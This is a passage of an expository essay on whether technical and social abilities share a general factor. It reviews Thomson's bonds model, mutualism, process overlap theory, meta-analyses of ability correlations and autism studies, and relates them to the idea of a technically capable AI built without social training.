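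A common cause is still a reasonable guess. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the dispute over g by comparing temperature with an economic index. If someone reads a set of cheap thermometers in many different places, the readings will correlate, and factor analysis will find one factor behind them, temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarizes many figures that rise and fall together, but it doesn't cause any company's success. If g is like temperature, changing it will change every test score, but if it is like an economic index, it only summarizes the scores and there is no underlying cause to remove.

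g predicts success at school and work, as its defenders often point out. An index that summarizes several separate abilities can do that too, so successful prediction doesn't show whether g is a single underlying ability.

### Thomson's dice

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) used dice to show that a table of correlations can look just like Spearman's without any general factor. Each of his ten imaginary tests was a set of dice, and a boy's score on a test was the total rolled. Some dice counted toward several tests, though never more than five of the ten, and the others counted toward only one. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their scores should correlate at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

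Thomson and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys to produce test scores with no general factor. He applied Spearman's check for a general factor, which should equal 1 when the factor is present, and it averaged 1.04. Thomson also calculated the correlations for ten tests that did have a general factor, in the form of 19 dice that counted toward every test. The two sets of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that telling them apart would require testing more than a thousand people.

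He didn't claim to have refuted g. As far as the mathematics went, he considered its existence an open question.

In later versions, Thomson supposed that each test draws its elements, which he called "bonds", at random from one large pool. He never committed himself to what the bonds were physically. If the pool contains 160 bonds, a test that uses 60 and a test that uses 40 will share 15 on average, as in the example above. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived this theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). A follow-up paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, concluded that the bonds model and the g model are statistically indistinguishable, although they give very different accounts of how the brain works.

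Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, takes this equivalence to suggest that Thomson had merely divided g into pieces. He argues that a bond that can help with any test is already a bit of general ability, and that the share of the pool a test uses is another way of expressing its g loading. The arithmetic supports him. The two tests in the example use 37.5% and 25% of the pool. The square roots of those shares are about 0.61 and 0.50, and multiplying them gives a correlation of 0.31, just as multiplying two g loadings would. Tredoux also objects that hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so something has to coordinate the work, and a pool of independent bonds can't do that.

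He is right about the algebra, but dividing g into separate parts greatly affects what can be removed. Removing 25 bonds from a pool of 160 leaves the other 135 intact, but if g is a single quantity, such as the speed of all mental processing, nobody can remove only the part that social tests use.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of g, also objected that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although Thomson's theory implies that they draw on few bonds. They added that some seemingly unrelated tests correlate more strongly than obviously similar ones, such as repeating digits forward and repeating them backward. Van der Maas and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they were unsure how robust these findings were. Jensen and Eysenck also thought the theory predicted that brain damage would cause general decline, whereas some patients lose only a very specific skill.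 That prediction assumes the damage falls on widely shared bonds. In the example, 25 of the 40 social processes play no part in the technical test, so damage limited to those 25 would not affect the technical score.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Abilities can also correlate without sharing any parts. If biologists surveyed several small lakes and found that those with good water also had more plants and a wider variety of animals, factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality. The biologists wouldn't need a hidden common cause to explain this factor, because plants, animals and water affect one another, so an advantage in one spreads to the others.

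Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed the mathematics of such ecosystems in 2006 to model how a child's mind develops. They call the theory mutualism. Its growth equation is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is how fast ability i is growing at a given moment. On the right, xᵢ is the ability's current level, aᵢ is its rate of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help. Genes and environment both affect Kᵢ.

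The first term describes how the ability grows by itself. Growth is slow at first because xᵢ is small, then speeds up, and stops as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ and the bracket shrinks to zero. The second term adds the help from all the other abilities. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and multiplying it by xⱼ means a stronger ability helps more. For example, a child with better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies then make the child's memory more efficient.

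Growth stops when the two terms cancel out, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each adult ability therefore equals its own limit plus the help it gets from the rest.

To see how this affects test scores, van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Each person's 16 limits were independent, so someone with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. The correlations between abilities were close to zero when the abilities didn't help one another, but rose to about 0.5 when every M was 0.05, and a single general factor then fitted the data well. The researchers then removed the help and made the limits correlate at 0.5, as they would if g were a common cause, and got results that looked almost the same.

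The simulated people whose abilities helped one another had no underlying g. One might do well on most tests because an exceptional memory improved their other abilities, and another because a gift for language did the same.

If there are only two abilities, their limits are independent and equally variable, and each helps the other equally, the correlation between them is 2M/(1 + M²). When M is 0.16, the correlation is 0.31, the same as in the example with 15 shared processes, even though these two abilities share no processes.

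The effect of losing an ability may depend on age. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that short-term memory is essential early in learning a skill but may no longer be involved once the skill is automatic. An adult could then lose short-term memory and keep the skill, whereas a child who never had it would struggle to learn the skill. The equation doesn't include this change, because in it abilities never stop helping each other.

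### Overlapping processes with a bottleneck

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is a modern relative of Thomson's theory. It holds that each test item requires several processes. Some are specific to one kind of content, such as words or shapes. Others are general executive processes, which control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that no single process is necessary for every item on every test. Tests correlate because many of them require the same executive processes.

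Under process-overlap theory, a person can make up for a weak specific process with another one in the same domain, but can't make up for a weak general process with a different general one, so the general processes act as a bottleneck (*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*).

In the social test's story about the curtains, a listener who loses track of the details may forget that the friend didn't know who had chosen the curtains. That listener will fail the item, however well they understand hurt feelings. In a simplified version of the theory, someone with a 90% chance of having the social understanding needed and a 50% chance of keeping track of the story would answer correctly 45% of the time.

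*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports an experiment that supports the idea of a bottleneck. People solved matrix puzzles while another task occupied part of their working memory. They did worse when the other task used executive control, but not when it used only the storage for sounds or images. Unlike a correlation, this shows what happens to reasoning when something interferes with one of its parts. However, the experiment did not test social understanding.

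Kovacs and Conway also simulated test scores from their theory and found that a model with g at the top fitted the scores, although the simulation included no general ability. In *What Is IQ?*, they conclude that the positive manifold doesn't require a general intelligence.

Navarro, Goring and Conway applied this reasoning to social ability in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* (2021). They analyzed 278 American students' scores on college admission tests in mathematics, English and reading, and on two measures of theory of mind, the Eyes test and a set of stories about social blunders. Other researchers had earlier analyzed part of the same dataset, treating *g* as a cause, and concluded that differences in theory of mind reflected "not much more than *g*". Navarro and colleagues instead treated *g* as an index and checked what each admission test contributed. They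 concluded that the link between intelligence and theory of mind depended partly on language and wasn't due solely to a general ability.

Their conclusion is plausible, since both measures of theory of mind depend on understanding words. But two of the three admission tests were verbal, which makes this a poor dataset for separating language from general ability.

### Differences between people and structure within one mind

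Eyesight adds nothing to the correlation between two abilities among people who all see well, and much of what the mind uses for both abilities could go undetected for the same reason. If we add 500 processes to the original example, all essential to both tests and equally good in everyone, the correlation is still 0.31. But the two abilities now share 515 processes, and damage to the 500 could ruin both. Mutualism can also make two abilities correlate even if they share no processes.

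Van der Maas and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as confusing how an ability works with why people differ in it. Practice may explain why some people play chess better than others, but not how anyone chooses a move. Likewise, one general factor in a population's test scores doesn't mean that each brain contains one module for intelligence.

Correlations between abilities can change when researchers study one person over time instead of comparing many people. Good typists tend to be both faster and more accurate than poor ones, but any typist who hurries will probably make more mistakes. Researchers can look for similar differences in mental abilities by testing the same people every day and checking whether they reason better on days when their memory is better. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person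 structures*, found that the pattern of correlations within one person differs from the pattern between people. Repeated testing still doesn't directly reveal the mechanisms behind the abilities, since a bad night's sleep could lower two unrelated abilities on the same day.

The problem is even clearer with machines. If a thousand identical copies of an AI system always gave the same answers, their technical and social scores would not vary, so there would be no correlation to measure. The system would still have an internal structure, and its designers would still need to know whether they could remove one ability without harming the other.

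### Attempts to tell the theories apart

Because one set of test scores can fit several theories, some researchers have followed people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies at the start improved more at matrix reasoning, and those who were better at matrix reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts that each ability helps the other grow, and it fitted the changes better than g theory or investment theory, in which people use fluid intelligence to acquire knowledge.

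Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. They also ran a simulation to check that such data could have favored a rival theory if that theory had been true. This is the best evidence for mutualism here, but it concerns vocabulary and matrix reasoning, not whether learning about machines helps children learn about people or the reverse.

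The psychologist Gilles Gignac argued against mutualism on the grounds that g is already stable at age three, when abilities have had little time to help each other. Van der Maas and Kan published a rebuttal. A more general problem is the theory's flexibility. According to *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, the help can be weak, one-way or absent between many pairs of abilities. This makes the theory realistic but hard to refute. Van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find something that correlates perfectly with g.

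*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), an online research note last updated in 2025, proposes a different check. If only two factors determine people's scores on ten tests, then apart from random error, everyone's scores must lie on a plane in ten-dimensional space. If Thomson was right and there are more abilities than tests, the scores don't have to lie on one. The note presents this only as an idea for future work, with the caveat that something may have been missed.

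Much recent writing is about how to interpret g. Tredoux's paper revives Spearman's side of the dispute, while *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) takes the network approach, in which traits such as intelligence arise from interacting parts. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) argues that the standard hierarchy of abilities describes how they cluster but not what keeps them together. It proposes that the mind compensates when one ability weakens. For instance, a person whose working memory is reduced by stress might rely more on long-term knowledge. If so, removing one part may do less visible harm than its usual role would suggest.

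*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) extends the dispute to machines, using the scores of 39 language models on standard AI tests. A positive manifold among models could come from a shared mechanism, such as the design nearly all of them use. But the models learned from overlapping collections of internet text, and later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. Either fact could make the scores correlate without the kind of common mechanism Spearman had in mind. Krakauer had complete scores for few models, so the analysis is better at showing how the correlations could mislead than at establishing what causes them.

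The theories may be compatible. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues combined them in a single model in which abilities help one another grow, some abilities are more central than others, and every test draws on several abilities.

### What each theory predicts for a machine without social training

If g is a common cause and something like it exists in machines, designers who build a machine that is brilliant at engineering have also built the general part of social ability. Leaving out social training would remove only the specific part. In the example with a loading of 0.40, people three standard deviations above the mean on g would score an average of 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on the social test. Those people have also had a lifetime of contact with others, so this figure can't be applied to a machine that has had none. But the theory favors Yudkowsky's expectation that such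 a machine would learn about people quickly once it had the chance. Reducing g to prevent this would also weaken the machine's engineering.

Thomson's theory is much more encouraging for Hubinger's STEM AI. In the worked example, the designers leave out the 25 purely social processes, so the machine has all 60 technical processes but only 15 of the 40 that the social test requires. However, the theory describes which processes a mind uses during a test, and doesn't rule out that the 60 technical processes could learn to do what the missing 25 would have done.

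In mutualism, leaving out social ability lowers technical ability. In the version with two abilities, if both limits are 1 and M is 0.16, each ability grows to 1.19. Without social ability, technical ability stops at 1, which is 16% lower. Designers might make up the loss by raising the technical limit, but that creates a different problem if the machine has even a trace of social ability, because greater technical ability would also raise social ability. With a technical limit of 10 and a social limit of still only 1, social ability would grow to about 2.7, more than twice the earlier 1.19.

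If social ability starts at exactly zero, it stays at zero in the equation, because xᵢ multiplies both terms. This makes sense for lakes, where good water can't produce fish if there are none to breed. It is much less certain for abilities, because a machine might work out from other knowledge that people have beliefs.

Process overlap theory predicts that a machine with good general processes but no specifically social ones could keep every detail of the curtain story in mind and still miss why the remark hurt. Better attention wouldn't solve this, because the item also requires social processes. The machine would have to learn those. The theory explains how people perform on tests but not how they acquire the processes the tests require.

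## How strongly technical and social ability go together

People with strong technical ability tend to have slightly better social ability than average. In the largest set of studies, the correlation between the two is about 0.3, much lower than the correlations among technical abilities. Correlations in other studies range from almost zero to 0.65, mostly because the studies measure social ability in different ways.

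The figure of 0.3 comes from Bryan and Mayer, who in 2021 pooled 2,322 correlations from 87 studies with about 24,600 participants. Two-thirds of the studies used university students. Every study included a scored test of emotional, social or personal intelligence. The averages were these:

| Types of test | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Thing-centered with thing-centered | 0.74 |
| Mixed with mixed | 0.62 |
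| People-centered with people-centered | 0.43 |
| Thing-centered with mixed | 0.43 |
| People-centered with mixed | 0.36 |
| People-centered with thing-centered | 0.29 |

The mixed tests are mainly verbal. Squaring these correlations shows that two technical abilities share 55% of their variation, but a technical and a social ability share only 8%. Someone's score on spatial puzzles is therefore a good guide to their mathematical ability but a poor guide to how well they read people. Bryan and Mayer (2020) found an average correlation of 0.52 to 0.66 among broad abilities in general, so the link between technical and social ability is about half as strong as usual.

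Emotional intelligence correlated at 0.29 with fluid reasoning, 0.24 with quantitative ability and 0.17 with spatial ability. The corresponding figures for tests of social intelligence were 0.30, 0.22 and 0.29. But the social intelligence tests correlated at only 0.23 with the emotional intelligence tests, no more strongly than with fluid reasoning. Because the two kinds of social test correlate so weakly with each other, it is hard to say how closely social ability is related to technical ability.

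The technical tests also don't closely match engineering. They include matrices, number series, mathematics and rotated shapes, but no test of mechanical reasoning. In one of the tests that Bryan and Mayer counted as spatial, test-takers arrange cartoon panels into a story, which usually involves people.

### How unreliable tests hide a link

Bryan and Mayer corrected their figures for imprecise measurement, using the method that Spearman demonstrated with his two shooters. The correction depends on each test's reliability, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* (Tsui, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to estimate reliability, such as checking whether a test's items give consistent results, whether people get similar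 scores when they retake it, and whether two raters give the same marks. By the usual rule of thumb, a reliability of 0.70 is good enough for early research, but careful work needs 0.80 or more.

Suppose that technical and social ability really correlate at 0.50, and that the technical test has a reliability of 0.81 and the social test 0.49. The correlation between the scores will be

0.50 × √(0.81 × 0.49) ≈ 0.32

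More than a third of the link has disappeared, although nothing about the people has changed.

Social tests are often this imprecise. The average reliability in Bryan and Mayer's studies was 0.74 for emotional intelligence and 0.63 for social intelligence, with one figure for the latter as low as 0.10. Correcting for a reliability of 0.10 more than triples a correlation, along with any error in it. The correction changes the overall average less. With typical reliabilities of about 0.73, a corrected correlation of 0.29 corresponds to roughly 0.21 between raw scores.

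Reliability also depends on who takes the test. In the Hinting Task, people work out what a character means by an indirect remark. Tsui and colleagues found that its internal consistency, or how well its items agree, was 0.71 among people with schizophrenia but only 0.55 among people without a psychiatric diagnosis. One likely reason is that most healthy adults find the hints easy, so luck accounts for more of the small differences between their scores. Since most studies of technical and social ability use healthy students, easy social tests will tend to make the link between the two abilities look weaker than it is.

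### Emotional intelligence as part of g

*Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) found that emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.80 on g, which seems to conflict with a correlation of 0.29. The 688 college students in the study took 15 tests of traditional abilities, such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, and six tests of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. A model that placed emotional intelligence among the broad abilities under g fitted their scores acceptably.

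All six emotional tests came from one commercial battery, so the result could have been specific to that battery. In *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019) repeated the analysis with different tests, which 830 people took online. Emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.70 on g, almost as high as the 0.74 for fluid intelligence.

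Multiplying those two loadings gives a correlation of 0.52 between emotional and fluid intelligence. But the only fluid test, which used series of letters and numbers, correlated at 0.28 to 0.35 with the three emotional tests. The model's figure is higher because the model removes measurement error and everything specific to a single emotional test, leaving only what perceiving, understanding and managing emotions have in common.

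That doesn't fully explain the gap, because Bryan and Mayer's 0.29 already allows for measurement error. The people in the replication were probably more varied, with ages ranging from 18 to over 70, whereas universities select students partly for ability. Correlations are usually higher in a more varied group. Some online participants may also have clicked through without reading, which would lower their scores on everything and make all the tests correlate. The study also had only one fluid test and one verbal test besides the emotional ones, so its version of g covers little of what psychologists usually mean by the term. Evans and colleagues call for replications with a wider range of tests.

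### How 0.34 becomes 0.65

The highest correlation, 0.65, comes from *General Intelligence (g), ACT Scores, and Theory of Mind* (Coyle, Elpers and colleagues, 2018), the earlier analysis of part of Navarro and colleagues' dataset. This is the correlation between g, based on the ACT admission tests, and a theory-of-mind factor, meaning whatever the two social tests (the Eyes test and the stories about social blunders) had in common. The same g correlated at about 0.34 with each test on its own.

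The two social tests correlated at only 0.27. If the factor alone explains that correlation, each test loads on it at about √0.27, or 0.52. Dividing 0.34 by 0.52 gives a link of 0.65. This figure is larger when the social tests correlate more weakly. If they had correlated at 0.40, the same 0.34 would have produced a link of only 0.54.

The method is sound if the two tests share only theory of mind, but both also require a good command of words. The factor may therefore partly measure vocabulary, in which case 0.65 is partly a correlation between verbal tests. Single tests give much lower figures. *Eyes and IQ*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Baker, Peterson and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.24 between intelligence and the Eyes test.

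### Whether the social tests measure one thing

If theory of mind is a single ability, people who do well on one test of it should do well on the others. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, tested this on 207 American undergraduates. The students took a short version of the Eyes test, explained why characters in stories told white lies or spoke ironically, and described short films of triangles that seem to coax or mock each other. They also answered questions about false beliefs nested up to seven levels deep, such as what one person thinks another wants a third to believe. As a fifth measure, they rated their own ability.

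The strongest correlation, between the stories and the false-belief questions, was 0.27. The Eyes test correlated with the other three performance tests at 0.07 to 0.11. Montgomery and colleagues cite an earlier study by Warnell and Redcay in which correlations among such tests ranged from about −0.12 to 0.13. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* reviews the evidence that such tests agree and reports an average correlation of only 0.09 between the Eyes test and similar stories across 27 samples.

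Low reliability partly explains these weak correlations. In Montgomery's study, reliability was 0.31 for the Eyes test and 0.48 for the stories. Spearman's correction, which estimates how strongly two tests would correlate if both were perfectly reliable, raises the figure for these two from 0.08 to about 0.21, and for the stories and the false-belief questions from 0.27 to about 0.47. But even after the correction, the Eyes test and the stories, two well-known tests of theory of mind, correlate less strongly than the average social test and the average technical test do in Bryan and Mayer's data.

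The Eyes test may belong with tests of perceiving emotions rather than with other theory-of-mind tests. *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, a meta-analysis of 61 studies and 8,611 people, found that it correlated at 0.48 with tests of perceiving emotions, 0.39 with other theory-of-mind tests and 0.32 with vocabulary, after correction for unreliability. Recognizing that someone looks worried is a different task from working out what they falsely believe. An engineer could be good at one and poor at the other, and a single score for social ability would not show this.

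A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. One way to check whether a test is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to, is to see whether high scorers do better in life at whatever the test is about. *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* (Hendel and Brysbaert, 2026) reports results from 227 paid online volunteers aged 30 to 60 who took four tests of recognizing or understanding emotions. Scores on the four tests correlated with one another and grouped together with vocabulary and general knowledge, but they were almost unrelated to how many friends and relatives people saw, how lonely they felt, or how satisfied they were with life. On one test, which uses short video clips, high scorers tended to be less confident in social situations (a correlation of −0.30).

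These comparisons rely on self-reports, and someone with poor social judgment may misjudge their own social life. Hendel and Brysbaert also describe a study that used records of behavior. Police officers who were better at recognizing emotions in body-camera videos had used force less often, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for shift and precinct.

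Hendel and Brysbaert also asked participants to choose between pairs of jobs, one with people and one with things, such as physician and astronautical engineer. These choices had almost no correlation with scores on the emotion tests. People who preferred to work with things recognized emotions about as well as everyone else, so a technical person's lack of interest in people isn't good evidence of a lack of ability.

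### How much of the link is language

We can use the correlations that Navarro and colleagues published to check whether their argument about language holds for mathematics. Among their students, mathematics scores correlated at 0.20 with the Eyes test and 0.24 with the stories, while English scores correlated at 0.30 and 0.33. Mathematics and English scores correlated with each other at 0.68.

If mathematics correlates with the Eyes test only because both correlate with English, their correlation should be 0.68 × 0.30, or 0.20, which is what the researchers observed. For the stories, the same calculation gives 0.22, and the observed correlation was 0.24. So among students who are equally good at English, those who are better at mathematics do hardly any better on the social tests. Mathematics does not explain the link between English and the Eyes test in the same way, because their correlation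 would then be about 0.14, less than half the observed 0.30.

Evans and colleagues' data show a similar pattern in a different group. Their verbal reasoning test correlated at 0.39 to 0.50 with the three emotional tests, and those links predict nearly all of the correlations between the emotional tests and the letter and number series. Völker also found that recognizing, understanding and managing emotions were related mainly to general knowledge, verbal fluency and word meaning. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a systematic review, cites a study in which emotional intelligence correlated at 0.19 with language achievement but at only 0.04 with mathematics achievement.

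The reason English scores predict social scores may still be that an English exam is a good measure of general reasoning. Coyle and colleagues favor this explanation because, after they removed g, what was specific to each admission test had almost no link with theory of mind. But their g was mostly verbal, so removing it also removed much of what is specific to language. A better study would include several nonverbal reasoning tests and social tests without words.

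Some evidence from emotion recognition counts against a purely verbal explanation. Across 133 samples, the ability to recognize emotions from faces, voices and bodies correlates at about 0.19 with intelligence, with similar correlations for verbal knowledge, fluid reasoning and spatial ability. Schlegel, Witmer and Rammsayer tested 214 people and found that fluid intelligence and the ability to detect fine sensory differences each separately predicted emotion recognition (*Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability*, 2017).

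The link can be much stronger when a test combines several types of cue. *The structure of multi-modal emotion recognition ability*, by Connolly, Lefevre and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.55 between general intelligence and emotion recognition measured this way. Intelligence had no association with recognizing whose face it was. Both abilities are useful in dealing with people, so general intelligence seems to go with only some of the skills that dealing with people requires.

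The correlation between technical and social ability among people with equal verbal skill is probably the most relevant of these human figures for a machine that learns mathematics and physics but sees very little human language. It is close to zero in Navarro and colleagues' data. But it is a correlation between people, so it gives only weak support to a design such as Hubinger's STEM AI.

### Someone three standard deviations above average

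About one person in 740 has technical ability at least three standard deviations above average. If technical and social ability have a correlation of r, people at exactly that level have an average social score of 3r, measured in standard deviations from the population average, and their scores have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). For a correlation of 0.30, the average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.95. If their scores follow a bell curve, about 17% of these people are below the population average in social ability.

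| Correlation | Expected social score | Below average socially | More than one standard deviation below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.90 | 17% | 2.3% |
| 0.50 | +1.50 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.65 | +1.95 | 0.5% | 0.005% |

In the whole population, the last two columns would be 50% and 16%. A city of a million people has about 1,350 who are at least three standard deviations above average technically. About 200 of them would be below average socially if the study that found a correlation of 0.30 is right, but only about four if the one that found 0.65 is right.

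The 0.30 is the better figure for engineers because it comes from tests of technical ability. The 0.65 describes the link between a largely verbal g and what two social tests have in common. By comparison, if two technical abilities correlate at 0.74, someone three standard deviations above average in one has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being below average in the other.

Even with a correlation of 0.30, the typical person in this example has better social ability than about 80% of the population, but it is still 2.1 standard deviations below their technical ability. Friends who compare the two may wrongly conclude that the person is bad with people. People with exceptional social ability may likewise be misjudged as bad at technical work, because their technical skills are usually much closer to average.

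These figures assume that ability follows a bell curve even far from the average and that the correlation is the same at every level of ability. Both assumptions are uncertain, and few studies have enough people at this level to test them.

### Whether the link weakens at high ability

In 1927, Spearman proposed that scores on mental tests correlate less strongly among people with high general ability, now called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If he was right, very able people should have more uneven abilities, and an outstanding engineer could be more likely to be weak socially than the table suggests.

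*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a test of this idea with 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers split them into high and low scorers on verbal reasoning, then checked how much of the variation on seven other tests one general dimension could explain. It explained 36% among the high scorers and 44% among the low scorers. When they split the children by spatial ability instead, the figures were 46% and 53%. Both differences are modest but in the direction Spearman expected.

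*Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017) is a meta-analysis of 408 studies from a century of research. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, it supported the general tendency, although only a little more than half of the studies directly confirmed it. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) used data from British twins tested at ages 7, 9 and 10. The general dimension explained more of the variation in scores among the less able children at every age, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant.

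Some of the effect may have nothing to do with ability. A child who is ill, unmotivated or confused by the instructions will do badly on every test. Having such children among the low scorers makes that group's results on different tests rise and fall together. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) used a simulation to show that these disturbances can produce the pattern Spearman described.

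The Irish and British studies show that traditional abilities may separate slightly at higher levels. They didn't include social tests, so they give no direct evidence that social ability separates from technical ability.

Anyone who studies only very able people will also find a weaker correlation, for a purely statistical reason. If technical and social ability correlate at 0.30 in the whole population, they will correlate at only about 0.11 among people at least two standard deviations above average technically. The correlation falls because technical scores vary much less within this group, even though the underlying relation between the abilities is the same. In a research laboratory where everyone has very high technical ability, the remaining differences in that ability would barely predict who understands people well.

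A better test is to compare very able people with everyone else. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project, has followed such people since they did exceptionally well on college admission tests at about 13. It has mostly tracked their education, careers and interests, so it adds little evidence about their ability to read people.

Studies of gifted people in general are more useful. *A meta-analytic review of emotional intelligence in gifted individuals* (2020) combined 81 comparisons from 17 studies and found that gifted people scored 0.12 standard deviations higher on average in emotional intelligence. This probably understates their advantage, because the average includes questionnaires in which people describe their own emotional skills, and the advantage tended to appear on tests with scored answers rather than on those questionnaires.

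In *Emotion Perception in Members of Norwegian Mensa*, Egeland (2019) tested 63 members of Mensa, which requires an IQ of at least 130, and 101 students and government employees. Both groups watched 22 film clips of a walking figure made of points of light and judged whether the movement expressed anger, happiness, sadness, fear or no emotion. The Mensa members scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher, and the difference grew when Egeland adjusted for age and sex. They were clearly better only at recognizing anger.

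The Mensa result is evidence against the suggestion by some researchers that intelligence helps with social tasks only up to a certain level. People with an IQ above 130 average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so an advantage of 0.4 standard deviations implies a correlation of a little under 0.2, close to the 0.19 for emotion recognition in general.

Egeland also checked whether the Mensa group contained a cluster of people who were very poor at reading emotions, which a good average could have hidden. The Mensa members' scores were, if anything, less spread out than those of the comparison group. However, he recruited them at a national Mensa meeting, which very intelligent people who find socializing difficult may have avoided.

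## Whether autism shows technical strength with weak social ability

The gifted autistic engineer is the usual example of a person who is good with machines and bad with people. Autism is a lifelong developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from difficulties in social communication, together with repetitive behavior, intense interests or unusual sensitivity to sound, light or touch. Because the diagnosis requires social difficulties, autistic people have trouble dealing with people almost by definition, although this is not quite the same as trouble working out what people think. The claim that they are technically strong needs separate evidence, since technical ability is not part of the diagnosis.

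If technical and social ability correlate at 0.30, people who are 1.5 standard deviations below average socially should be about 0.45 standard deviations below average technically. A group with weak social ability and average technical ability would therefore be slightly better technically than its social ability predicts, even without any special gift for engineering.

### Three adults and fifteen boys

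*A mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist with Asperger syndrome* (Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, 1999) describes three adults who seem to combine strong technical ability with weak social ability. Asperger syndrome was then a separate diagnosis for people who met the criteria for autism but had no delay in language or general intellectual development. The mathematician was a professor who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, and the other two were university students. All three had trouble with the Eyes test, although they could tell from the same photographs whether the person was male or female. They had no such trouble reasoning about the physical world. The researchers concluded that theory of mind is independent of IQ, physical reasoning and executive function (the control of attention and behavior).

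These three cases show that someone can be among the best mathematicians alive and still do badly on the Eyes test. But with only three people, all picked by the researchers for their achievements, we can't tell how common the combination is.

Two years later, Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, in *Studies of Theory of Mind*, reported a study of 15 boys with Asperger syndrome. The boys were just over 13 on average and had an average IQ of 97. They answered 20 multiple-choice questions about everyday physics, which their schools had not taught, and took a children's version of the Eyes test with 28 photographs. These were the average scores:

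| | Physics test (out of 20) | Eyes test (out of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Boys with Asperger syndrome | 16.3 | 12.6 |
| Comparison boys | 10.6 (aged 12–13) | 20.2 (aged 10–12) |
| Comparison girls | 9.9 (aged 12–13) | 21.0 (aged 10–12) |

In physics, the boys with Asperger syndrome scored about two standard deviations above the comparison boys. On the Eyes test, they did about as well as children aged 6 to 8. They were average for their mental age on a matrix-reasoning test, so a general advantage in reasoning doesn't explain their physics scores.

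This study shows the profile more clearly than any other, but it has serious weaknesses. One group of comparison children took the physics test and another took the Eyes test, and neither group took an IQ test. The 15 boys were also not a typical group. They all attended the country's only special school for Asperger syndrome, which was residential because their difficulties had severely disrupted their earlier schooling and family life.

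The Eyes test also gave the oldest comparison children an advantage. The researchers kept a photograph only if more than half of the 10- to 12-year-olds chose the intended word, then used the same children's scores as the standard. Children aged 8 to 10, whose answers didn't affect the choice of photographs, averaged about 18. That is still more than five points above the average for the boys with Asperger syndrome, but the gap is smaller than the table suggests.

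Among the 15 boys, those who did better in physics tended to do worse on the Eyes test (correlation −0.63). Baron-Cohen and colleagues had expected a negative correlation if the two abilities trade off against each other, a positive one if they depend on a shared system, and none if they are independent. The boys' scores look like a trade-off, but with only 15 people, the true correlation could easily be anywhere between about −0.2 and −0.9. In the far larger set of studies that Bryan and Mayer pooled, however, technical and social tests correlate positively.

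A pair of matched tasks gives better evidence that the social difficulty can be specific. In one, a child takes a Polaroid photograph of an object, and the experimenter moves the object while the picture develops. The child then says where the object will be in the photograph. The task has the same structure as the story of Sally and her marble, but it asks about an outdated photograph instead of a person's outdated belief. Two studies found that autistic children answered correctly about the photograph but did poorly on questions about a person's false belief, so keeping track of outdated information was not the whole problem. However, understanding a photograph takes no special technical talent, so these results support intact but not superior technical ability.

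### Later tests of technical skill

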